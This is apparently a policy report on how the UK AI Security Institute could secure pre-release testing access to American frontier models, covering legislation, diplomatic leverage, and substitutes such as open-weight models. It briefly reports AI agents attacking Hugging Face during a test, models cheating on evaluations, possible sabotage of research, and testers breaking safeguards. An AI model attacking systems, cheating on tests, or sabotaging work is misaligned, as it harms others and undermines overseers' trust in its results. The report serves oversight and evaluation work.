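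On 6 December Reynolds told the BBC that Britain might pass a law and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He also said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear, in comments reported by the Press Association (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Days earlier the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

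Reynolds and Burnham do not quite contradict each other, because independent checks could come from an international agreement or from voluntary arrangements like today's. But the government spent the autumn saying it might legislate, and its business secretary then rejected the legal duty that would have given AISI secure access.

### Which models a law would cover

A British testing law would need to define which models it covers. The computing power used to train a model is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. A threshold based on ability would fit the purpose better, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether they had a legal right to test it.

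A compulsory testing law could apply to any model that its developer puts in its top risk category, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Developers would then have a reason to rate their models lower, so ministers would need the power to add any model that a company had underrated.

Compulsory testing would be harder to apply to open-weight models. The committee observed that Chinese developers are increasingly producing such models, and that these are hard to control after release. By the time AISI can test one freely, the developer can no longer withdraw it. Access before release would therefore be especially valuable, but a British penalty would do little to deter a Chinese developer with no British business.

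### What would trigger the duty

Parliament could attach the duty to developing a model, releasing it or supplying it in Britain. The choice may affect whether the duty covers a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to American organisations on 1 September. Anthropic sold Fable 5.1, the same underlying model with more safeguards, to the public.

| The duty applies when a developer | Would it have covered Mythos 5.1? | Main difficulty |
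|---|---|---|
| trains a model in Britain | Probably not, since Anthropic is an American company | It would burden Google DeepMind, based in London, more than its rivals |
| releases a model anywhere | Yes | Britain would be regulating an American company's dealings with American customers |
| supplies that version in Britain | No | A developer could avoid testing by keeping its most dangerous version out of Britain |
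| supplies any version in Britain | Yes, through Fable 5.1 | Developers could dispute whether two products are the same model |

According to Constantin, Byrne argues that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is the easiest version of compulsory testing to defend legally, because countries routinely set conditions for foreign products. But a law that covered only the product on sale would not have applied to the model that caused the September dispute. The law would have to cover the underlying model and allow AISI to test it with the extra safeguards off.

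None of the four versions would cover a model that a developer trains in America and uses only internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a duty tied to sale would not have given AISI a right to examine them first. The committee also wants controls on training and internal use, but it acknowledges that most leading developers are in America and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

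### Timing, secrets and penalties

The phrase "before release" would be too vague for a statute, because a developer could comply by handing over a model the evening before launch. AISI's tests of Fable 5 were still unfinished when Anthropic released it in June. A minimum testing period of several weeks, starting when AISI receives a nearly final version, would avoid a repeat.

A long minimum wait has drawbacks. Anthropic now releases a new version of Mythos every two or three months, so waiting 30 days for each would take up a third to a half of that time. The law would also need an exception for repairs. Without one, Anthropic would have had to wait a month before fixing the flaw that Amazon's researchers reported.

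Developers would want legal protection for what they hand over. As part of a government department, AISI is subject to freedom-of-information law. That law has exemptions for commercial secrets and national security, but a company might want an explicit ban on disclosure, with criminal penalties for leaks. After AISI's August testing incident, companies could also reasonably ask for minimum security standards and compensation if a mistake by the institute harms them. Testing on the developer's own servers would reduce the risk of theft. It would also let the developer watch the tests, unless the law restricted its logs, as the EU's rules can.

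The penalty has to be large enough that a developer would rather comply than pay it. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and ask a court to block a service. Parliament could copy these powers for AI. A block is the stronger threat, but it would cut British businesses off from the model, which is what Reynolds fears.

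### If Washington forbids what Britain demands

Suppose an American developer plans to launch a model in the United States and Britain on 1 March. A British law requires it to give the model to AISI 30 days before selling it in Britain, so by 30 January. In mid-January the White House asks the company not to share the model with foreign governments before the launch.

The company could share the model anyway and annoy the White House. It could withhold the model, sell it in Britain on 1 March and risk the fine. Or it could launch in America on 1 March, give AISI the model that day and start selling it in Britain on 31 March. A cautious company would probably choose the last option, which would satisfy both governments. AISI would then test the model before British customers could buy it but after Americans had begun using it, and British businesses would get it a month later than their American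 competitors.

A formal order from the Commerce Department could have the same result if it covered only unreleased models. If the order barred all foreigners from the model, as the June order did, the company could not sell it in Britain, so the British duty would not apply and AISI would get no access.

If release anywhere triggered the duty, the company could not avoid it by launching late in Britain. It would break British law on 1 March unless it disobeyed the US government. Britain would then have to collect the fine from the company's British business, because American courts generally do not enforce foreign governments' penalties.

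Parliament would also have to decide whether a foreign prohibition excuses a developer. Excusing developers in every case could let the White House block testing with a phone call, while never excusing them would mean punishing companies for obeying their own government. A sensible compromise would be to excuse a developer only when it can show a binding legal order. Under that rule, the White House would have had to choose in September 2026 between issuing such an order, with a legal basis that a court could examine, and accepting that developers would share their models with AISI. A determined administration could still block access by issuing an order.

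### The case for compulsion

Ed Newton-Rex complains that a voluntary institute is toothless, which is accurate as a description of the law. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before AISI had tested it, which a testing duty would have made unlawful in Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anything will be done when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

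A right of access would address only part of Newton-Rex's complaint. To address the rest, Parliament would have to give ministers or a regulator the power to stop a launch.

Beyond access, the committee argues that decisions about which risks society should accept belong to a government accountable to Parliament.

Compulsory testing could help a developer that wants to cooperate, because the law would bind its rivals too. It would also give the developer a stronger reason to refuse when the White House asks it to withhold a model. Had such a law been in force in September, a developer could have said that withholding the model was illegal in a country where it does business, instead of only that it preferred to keep sharing with Britain.

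### The case against compulsion

Reynolds's warning about losing access combines two dangers. British customers might get new models late or not at all, and AISI might lose the early access it now has.

Developers sometimes delay launches because of regulation. Google opened its chatbot Bard to British and American users in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data-protection regulator asked for more information. But OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra in Europe a month after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so the Astra launch is only partial evidence that compulsory testing would not delay launches there.

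Avoiding legislation that might provoke the White House did not protect AISI's access, which the institute lost in September 2026. Reynolds could fairly reply that access returned within weeks, after Narayan lobbied quietly, and that the lobbying might have failed if Britain had been threatening American companies with fines.

A less obvious risk is that compulsory testing would reduce cooperation from developers. No statute could list everything a useful test might need, and a company's lawyers might advise it to provide only what the law required. Developers can also show AISI a weakness without risking a fine, an advantage over the EU's AI Office that AISI could lose.

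Parliament could reduce this danger by leaving AISI as a research body and giving ministers the power to compel testing. Ministers would use it only after a developer had refused a reasonable request, and the law could forbid them to fine a company over a weakness it had disclosed voluntarily. Most testing would then continue as it does now. But companies would know that ministers could compel them, and some of the trust might still disappear.

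Retaliation is a real possibility. Britain's online safety rules have already helped to delay the revival of the Technology Prosperity Deal. The US administration would probably object more strongly to a law forcing American companies to hand over unreleased models, and it could respond by repeating the September request.

Parliament could pass such a law alone, although Reynolds also said that no single country could. His stronger argument is that a developer can refuse to do business in one country more easily than in many, so a duty that several countries adopted together would be harder to avoid. The committee is taking evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety in 2027, but it also wants the government to act at home in the short term.

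## What leverage host countries have

To influence a developer, a host country can legally require it to share models. It can also make its own tests more useful, buy from companies that cooperate, or try to change policy in Washington. Any of these might have helped against the White House's informal request in September, but only a change in American policy would help against an export ban like the one in June.

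### How a developer might decide

A simple model explains the difference. It is an illustration, not a finding from any study. Suppose a developer shares an unreleased model with a foreign institute when

B + H > C + U

where

- B is what the developer gains from the testing, such as bug reports and public trust;
- H is the host country's penalty for refusing;
- C is the cost of sharing, including staff time and the risk of a leak;
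- U is the home government's penalty for sharing.

H and U depend on both how likely a penalty is and how large it would be. If a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that officials will impose a penalty costing it $40 million, U is $8 million. The amounts in the table are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | B | H | C | U | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
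| No American objection | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 > 4 | Shares |
| Informal request | 10 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 < 12 | Withholds |
| Request, but more useful tests | 13 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 13 > 12 | Shares |
| Request, but safer testing | 10 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 > 9 | Shares |
| Request, but a small host penalty | 10 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 13 > 12 | Shares |
| Legal ban | 10 | 0 | 4 | 1,000 | 10 < 1,004 | Withholds |
| Legal ban and a large host penalty | 10 | 500 | 4 | 1,000 | 510 < 1,004 | Withholds |

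The request changes the decision by a margin of only $2 million, so a modest change in B, C or H would reverse it. B and H together would have to exceed $1,004 million to outweigh the ban. Even then, money may not be enough, because deliberately breaching American export controls can carry up to 20 years in prison.

A ban can also reduce a host country's leverage. If an order bars all foreigners from using a model, as the June order did, the developer has already lost its customers in the host country, so that country can no longer threaten to take them away.

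Companies don't always calculate this way. RUSI recounts how Anthropic got into a damaging fight with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But no developer appears to have taken a similar risk to keep AISI's tests going.

### What a country can credibly offer or demand

Leverage works only if the other side believes the country would use it. Offers are easy to believe, and so are conditions on a purchase the country could do without.

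Testing expertise makes granting access more useful to developers, and it is the only source of leverage with a good public record. Anthropic and OpenAI both repaired safeguards after testers at the UK's AISI broke them. Bloomberg describes AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Stan, so few other institutes could offer as much expertise. A smaller institute might do better to specialise, for example in breaking safeguards in its own language.

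But expertise did not protect AISI in September. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) called the arrangement behind AISI's early access "a system of patronage" that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspected, of the US government.

Rivalry between developers can give host countries a little more leverage, because a developer that refuses access looks worse if its competitor has agreed. In early July, the European Commission already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it was still seeking access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Host countries lose this advantage when the White House asks every developer to refuse.

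Secure facilities reduce the trouble developers expect from sharing their models. AISI's August incident gave developers a reason to expect trouble, and the institute has since tightened its network controls. It could go further by having staff with security clearance test the most dangerous models in a building without internet access. Good security might also give American officials less reason to object to sharing.

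Governments can use contracts to reward developers that cooperate or penalize those that don't. Britain could refuse to buy any frontier model that AISI had not tested, and it would not need a new AI law to do so, since customers routinely set safety requirements. But there is no public evidence that Britain has tied contracts to early access, and its memoranda with developers include wording meant to keep the agreements separate from purchasing. The condition would also apply only to models the government wanted to buy, which might not include a restricted one like Mythos 5.1.

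Host countries could influence Washington directly through larger purchases of American AI. The American AI Exports Program aims to sell allies complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, partly to keep them from turning to China. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, reports that the Commerce Department sought proposals from groups of companies between April and June. The programme was still at an early stage a year after its announcement. GPPi expects the American sales effort to become more important as Chinese open-weight models approach the frontier.

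A country could agree to buy such a package on the condition that its institute can test each new model before the supplier installs it. This would put pressure on the department that also administers export controls. No country appears to have made this demand, but Japan and South Korea may have an opportunity to do so. The United States announced arrangements with both countries on AI exports and supply chains during a trip in October 2025. Mintz (2025) noted that many of the agreements from that trip were non-binding and that formal contracts had yet to follow.

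Countries with power to spare can strike a similar bargain over data centres. Developers need enormous amounts of electricity, so a host can ask for early testing in return for land, grid connections and quick permits. This would raise B. The United Arab Emirates is hosting a very large data-centre project for OpenAI, but that does not seem to have made its access secure. In July its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that it was "very important" to include trusted and strategic partners in decisions about controls. Britain has less to offer, because its industrial electricity is among the most expensive in the developed world.

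Intelligence cooperation could lower U, because the NSA has a say in American policy on frontier models and already trusts GCHQ. GCHQ could vouch for AISI's security or provide a classified site for its tests. Neither government has announced such an arrangement.

Google DeepMind's researchers in London do much of Google's AI research, and their presence already makes a broad ban on foreigners using frontier models less likely, even without a threat from Britain. It has done less to secure testing before release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before AISI, which is also in London, had seen it.

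### Threats that would hurt the host more

A host country can gain leverage over a developer by blocking its product. In spring 2023, Italy's data-protection regulator forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there. The service returned about a month later, after OpenAI added age checks and more information about privacy.

That episode is a poor guide to 2026, because Italians could manage without a four-month-old chatbot and the US government had not told OpenAI to resist. When the June order took Fable 5 away from British businesses, the British government lobbied to get it back, so a developer would have reason to doubt that it would deliberately cut off access itself. A fine under the EU's AI Act or a British testing law would be easier to impose, because customers would keep the product.

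Britain could also threaten Google DeepMind with export controls. These cover transfers of technology as well as goods, so ministers could try to make Google obtain a licence before moving research from London to California. But that would give Google a strong reason to move the researchers instead, and Britain would then lose jobs, tax revenue and the only leading developer based there. Shutting down an American company's data centres would also be self-defeating, since British customers use them and the company could run its models elsewhere.

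The most powerful threats are to withhold exports needed to make advanced computer chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print these chips. Japan supplies specialised chemicals and other equipment. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If these countries stopped exports, American developers would eventually run short of computing power, which could harm the United States enough to change its policy.

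If the Netherlands or South Korea restricted chip-related exports to the United States, the exporters would suffer first. Chip factories could keep using the machines they already have, while the Dutch manufacturer ASML would immediately lose sales. ASML's machines also contain American technology, which Washington could withhold. Its customers are mainly in Asia, so a Dutch ban meant for the United States would hit Taiwan and South Korea as well. South Korea, for its part, depends on American troops for its defence. So far Washington has pressured the Dutch government, persuading it to limit ASML's sales to China, rather than the reverse.

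Such a threat also becomes less effective over time. In 2019, during a political dispute, Japan restricted exports of three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The South Koreans found other suppliers and developed domestic ones, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

China has shown that threatening to restrict supplies can change American export policy. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Within a month the United States agreed to suspend for a year a new rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China dominates the processing of these metals and was prepared for a long confrontation. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are allies that rely on the United States for protection, and early access to models for testing would hardly justify, on its own, risking a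 similar confrontation.

Withholding intelligence would be just as hard to justify. Britain receives a great deal of intelligence from the United States, and an interruption in sharing could endanger lives in both countries. News organisations reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing some information about suspected drug boats because it feared complicity in unlawful American strikes. If the reports are right, Britain is willing to withhold intelligence for a narrow legal reason, but withholding it to bargain over an AI model would be very different.

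### The trusted-partner scheme discussed at the G7

The June order led American allies to seek a formal exemption. At a dinner on 15 June, at the start of the G7 summit in Evian, France, delegates raised the idea with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Under the exemption, a limited number of "trusted partners" would regain access to American frontier models. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites diplomats as saying that these partners could be countries or companies.

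European leaders appealed to American interests instead of threatening retaliation. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that both sides would benefit if the EU used the best models. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), she said that Europe and the United States rely on each other's technology and have closely linked financial systems. She also praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. Allies with better cyber defences would also help the United States against China.

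Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led alliance to set AI rules. Canada supported the idea, but the discussion produced nothing binding, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

The summit did not create the trusted-partner scheme either. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described it as "an idea floated over dinner". French President Emmanuel Macron listed nine statements the leaders had adopted unanimously, on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling, and none was about frontier models. The leaders did ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

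In his closing remarks in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), Macron said that the answer to dangerous models "cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". He announced that the leaders had agreed to build a platform where democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about security. Ministers were to finish the work in September.

Meanwhile the EU negotiated on its own. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) pointed out that the EU had to deal with the government that could switch the models off as well as with the company that made them. Once Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, allies no longer needed an exemption, which removed much of the urgency.

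The G7's digital ministers, including the American representative, met online on 20 October. The French chair's statement called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents, and mentioned a possible high-level group to link the G7's separate work on technology, cybersecurity, finance and foreign policy. The statement relied on voluntary cooperation with developers. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report on the meeting, does not mention a trusted-partner scheme.

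Even a working scheme might not have helped safety institutes much, because the diplomats wanted an exemption that would let allies use models, mainly for cyber defence. A bank could become a trusted partner and receive Mythos 5 after its release while AISI was still waiting for the next version.

The United States would also choose the partners and could presumably remove them. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that this would rank America's allies by giving some broad access, some limited access and others none. A government that wanted more access, or feared losing what it had, would have a reason to give way to the United States in other disputes.

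### A guarantee between governments

In August, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey proposed that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with the US government instead of relying on contracts with companies. Their white paper, summarised in the university's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), is about access to models that protect essential services, not access for testing. But safety institutes have the same problem, since a developer cannot promise access that its government may forbid.

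A useful guarantee for AISI would have to cover unreleased models by name or category, because a promise about "AI services" could be read to cover only products on sale. It could require notice and consultation before any restriction, and let AISI finish tests already under way. It could also limit how long American agencies' own review may delay AISI's testing. For example, AISI could be free to begin unless those agencies objected within ten days. The agencies could still go first, but they would not use up the whole period before release.

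Such a promise would lower U by making officials less likely to punish a developer for sharing. Its effect would depend on its legal form. The Technology Prosperity Deal was a written agreement between governments, and the United States suspended it within three months. A treaty would be firmer, but two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve it. The US government would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, which was the reason it gave for the June order.

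Nuclear cooperation between the United States and Britain shows both the weakness and the value of these guarantees. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed during the Second World War to share atomic research, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the sharing. Cooperation resumed under a binding agreement in 1958, after Britain had become a more useful partner by building its own hydrogen bomb. That agreement is still in force.

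In 2024 the United States stopped requiring licences for many defence exports to approved users in Britain and Australia, as part of their AUKUS security pact. A similar exemption could cover the safety institutes of close allies. It would protect developers from the licensing problem that arose in June, though it would not prevent informal requests to withhold a model.

The Surrey paper argues that unexplained restrictions on AI could make allies duplicate American models. That argument might persuade Washington to offer a guarantee. Europe paid for its own satellite-navigation system, Galileo, because the United States might switch off GPS. Russia revived its own system and China built another. This kind of pressure works slowly, since Galileo took well over a decade to begin operating. The paper also says Britain can't compete head-on with American and Chinese developers.

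### Joint bargaining by middle-sized countries

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle-sized countries negotiate from weakness when each deals with a great power alone, because they compete to be the most accommodating. In September his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to foreign counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

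In the model, a group of countries could add their penalties together. If five countries each impose a penalty of $3 million, H is $15 million, more than enough to outweigh the mild request. The countries could also share a testing centre. Working separately with five institutes at $4 million each would cost a developer $20 million. A joint centre might cost it $6 million and still give all five countries the results. However, the countries would need to manage security jointly, and a single American request could cut all of them off.

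Britain has the testers, the EU has legal powers, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply the chip industry. The members could ask for assured testing before joining new American projects. Washington would find this easier to accept than a threat to stop existing exports.

The EU and several European governments missed a chance to bargain for access to frontier models in late June, when they joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and AI components. The White House was restricting their access to those models at the time, and Axios reported no promise of access in return for joining. The Europeans may have had good reasons to sign, because they also want secure supplies.

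A group of countries would be hard to hold together. The White House could offer one member access to the next Mythos if it broke with the others, and Britain would be the most likely to get such an offer. Britain's AISI already has more access than its peers, so it has more to lose by insisting on equal treatment. A more realistic agreement might let members accept separate access but require them to share test results and protest together if any of them were cut off.

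### When Washington sets the conditions

The United States can also use access to win concessions on unrelated matters. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on exports of American technology and chips to countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. Two months earlier he had broken off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

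Rules on online speech have become part of these disputes. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. The lawyer Preston Byrne linked these rules to AISI's loss of Mythos 5.1, but he was giving his own opinion in a post on X. No American official appears to have made the link publicly.

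A US threat to withhold models from AISI is more credible than most threats Britain could make, because the US government would lose little by carrying it out. American companies would lose some free testing but keep their British customers. A threat to cut off all British users would be less credible, because those companies would lose sales.

Giving in could be expensive for Britain. Its digital services tax raised about £800 million in 2024–25, far more than early access to a few models could be worth by itself. A concession would also show Washington that the threat works. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Axios that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". Britain has not been as explicit, and trade negotiators might be tempted to settle AISI's access as a small part of a larger deal. That could restore access quickly, but the institute could lose it again in the next trade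 dispute.

### Whether leverage explains the October reversal

No known leverage explains why the White House dropped its request. Butcher mentions no offer or threat behind the lobbying by AI minister Kanishka Narayan. Lobbying can convey a threat, but it can also work by persuading officials that a policy is mistaken.

Britain made no visible concession. The two governments had not settled their trade disputes, and Narayan criticised developers the day after the news broke. There is also no sign of a new British penalty or a threat involving intelligence, contracts or Google DeepMind.

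Developers resumed sharing because the White House withdrew its objection, which brought U close to zero. AISI's usefulness and improved security would have raised B and lowered C, and they may have helped Narayan make his case. But the institute was almost as useful in September, when the request was in force.

Allied pressure seems to have had even less to do with the end of the June order. Allies asked for exemptions around the G7 summit and got none. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official as saying that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. The heads of various agencies gradually approved further fixes, and the models returned on 1 July. This is the government's account, but it fits the timing of the new classifier.

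A more likely explanation for October is that American agencies had already had time to examine Mythos 5.1, so officials could let Narayan have what he wanted without giving up much. Britain would need more leverage to regain access early in a model's life, when American officials have the most reason to refuse.

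## What an institute can do without early access

A safety institute that cannot get a model before release can still learn about it in other ways, but most of these also require consent from the US government or an American company.

| Substitute | What it preserves | What it loses | American consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts on release day | Independent tests of the real product | Time before release, and a view behind the safeguards | Not beyond buying an account, but an export order can close it |
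| Results from CAISI or the developer | Findings from people who had the model early | Choice of tests and the means to check them | Yes |
| Staff inside a US institute or company | Early and close access | Freedom to report home | Yes, from the host and the US government |
| Independent evaluators such as METR | Expert testing before release | Control over what they test and publish | Yes, from the developer |
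| Open-weight models | Complete access, including the weights | The particular model in question | No, once the weights are public |
| Domestic models | Complete access from the start of training | Relevance to American models | Not for the model, but usually for the chips |

### Ordinary accounts

An institute can open an account on release day, but its results will take longer. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that about 1,000 test runs should take a day, but the work typically takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated. New versions arrive every two or three months, so two weeks is a large part of the time a model spends as the newest version.

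An institute can still test some of a released model's capabilities with the safeguards in place. Anthropic lets every Fable 5.1 user look for vulnerabilities in source code, so an institute could measure how well the model finds flaws. But Anthropic's classifiers block riskier hacking requests and some harmless ones, so the institute would have to break the safeguards to learn how well the model exploits flaws. A developer can also ban an account that keeps trying.

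### Results from CAISI and developers

CAISI tests unreleased American models, but other governments learn only what it publishes or sends them. It has been freer to share its work on Chinese models. On 23 July 2026, after officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports, it published a joint study with AISI, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes could evidently still work together when the model was not American. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models.

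An institute without early access can still learn from a developer's system card, which is available on release day. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal hacking tests. AISI had already tested Mythos 5, so it could treat its own results as a rough minimum for the new model. But it could not check Anthropic's comparison or tell how far above that minimum the new model was.

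### Staff inside American organisations

Britain and the United States planned staff exchanges in both of their agreements on the institutes, but there is no public sign that AISI staff have tested unreleased models through these exchanges.

Developers have started to admit private evaluators. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that outside evaluators would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, including the ability to observe models during training and question staff. Faculty, an AI firm founded in London and now part of Accenture, leads the work. It was gaining this access in the same month that the British government's own institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1.

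Secondment to San Francisco would give a British official limited protection from American policy. It would not have helped in June, because the export-control order also covered foreigners inside the United States. The host would also decide what the official could tell London. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Independent evaluators

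METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.1 before release, although AISI could not. METR had access to the model for ten business days and could see its reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. METR studied only how well the model could do AI research. A government worried about hacking or biological weapons would need different tests, and paying METR to run them would not oblige Anthropic to provide the model.

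In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. A foreign government relying on the assessment would mostly be trusting METR's judgement.

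The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to Anthropic, which can also revoke METR's access at will. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

AISI's access is just as revocable as METR's, but a request to keep models from foreign testers doesn't affect METR. The White House has encouraged independent testing through its Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies including Anthropic pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A formal export order could still limit what METR could send a foreign client.

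### Open-weight models

An institute can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and study its internal workings without telling the developer, and nobody can take the copy back. But the open-weight model is a substitute for the one the institute wanted to study.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI measured how far open-weight substitutes trail the best closed models, whose weights are private. It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each, it looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

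AISI began with 70 short hacking tasks, the hardest of which would need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

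The institute then ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro.

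The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and had since narrowed. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Even a small institute can afford such tests. At advertised prices, a full-length network attack cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

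AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. By the end of the year, an open model had reached a similar level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

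Moonshot deliberately reduced the offensive hacking ability of its new Kimi model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If more developers do this, open models will become a worse guide to what closed models can do. Institutes already cannot use open models to learn how well Anthropic's safeguards work or whether a particular Claude model would sabotage research.

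The US government could also make open models harder to use. The University of Surrey researchers note that it has reportedly considered restricting Americans' access to Chinese open models. If it persuaded allies to do the same, those allies could lose their fallback as well as their main supply of models.

### How large a lag of four to seven months is

METR's time horizon offers a way to translate months into ability. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If an open model is a given number of months behind, the closed model's time horizon is longer by a factor of

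2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)

If the length of software tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a four-month lag between open and closed models means a difference of about 2.2 times in task length, and a seven-month lag means about 3.9 times. So if the best open model could handle tasks that take a person ten hours, the best closed model could handle tasks of roughly 22 to 39 hours.

This is only an illustration, because AISI measured the lag in hacking, while METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering and machine learning. Open models may be closer to the frontier in one skill than in another.

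AISI has its own time horizon for hacking, which allows a fairer comparison. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in February 2026 that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the factors fall to about 1.8 and 2.8. They may be too low, since models released after February beat that projection.

Errors in METR's estimate matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the time horizons themselves were less reliable. A 10% change in the doubling time would put the larger factor between about 3.4 and 4.5.

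### Domestic models and the British sovereignty plan

If a British company built a frontier model, AISI would not need American permission to test it. RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) reports that the start-up Cosine is working on "sovereign frontier models", but the Surrey researchers call the general aim of building frontier AI domestically impossible.

Public support for British AI developers is modest by frontier standards. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes awards of up to one million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Meta used about 31 million to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Even if a British model succeeded, AISI would learn little from it about flaws in the American models that British companies use.

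Britain's £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan is mostly about chips. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, came out on 8 June, four days before the US export-control order. Its summary of spending lists no money specifically for testing AI models, but some of the money could help AISI indirectly.

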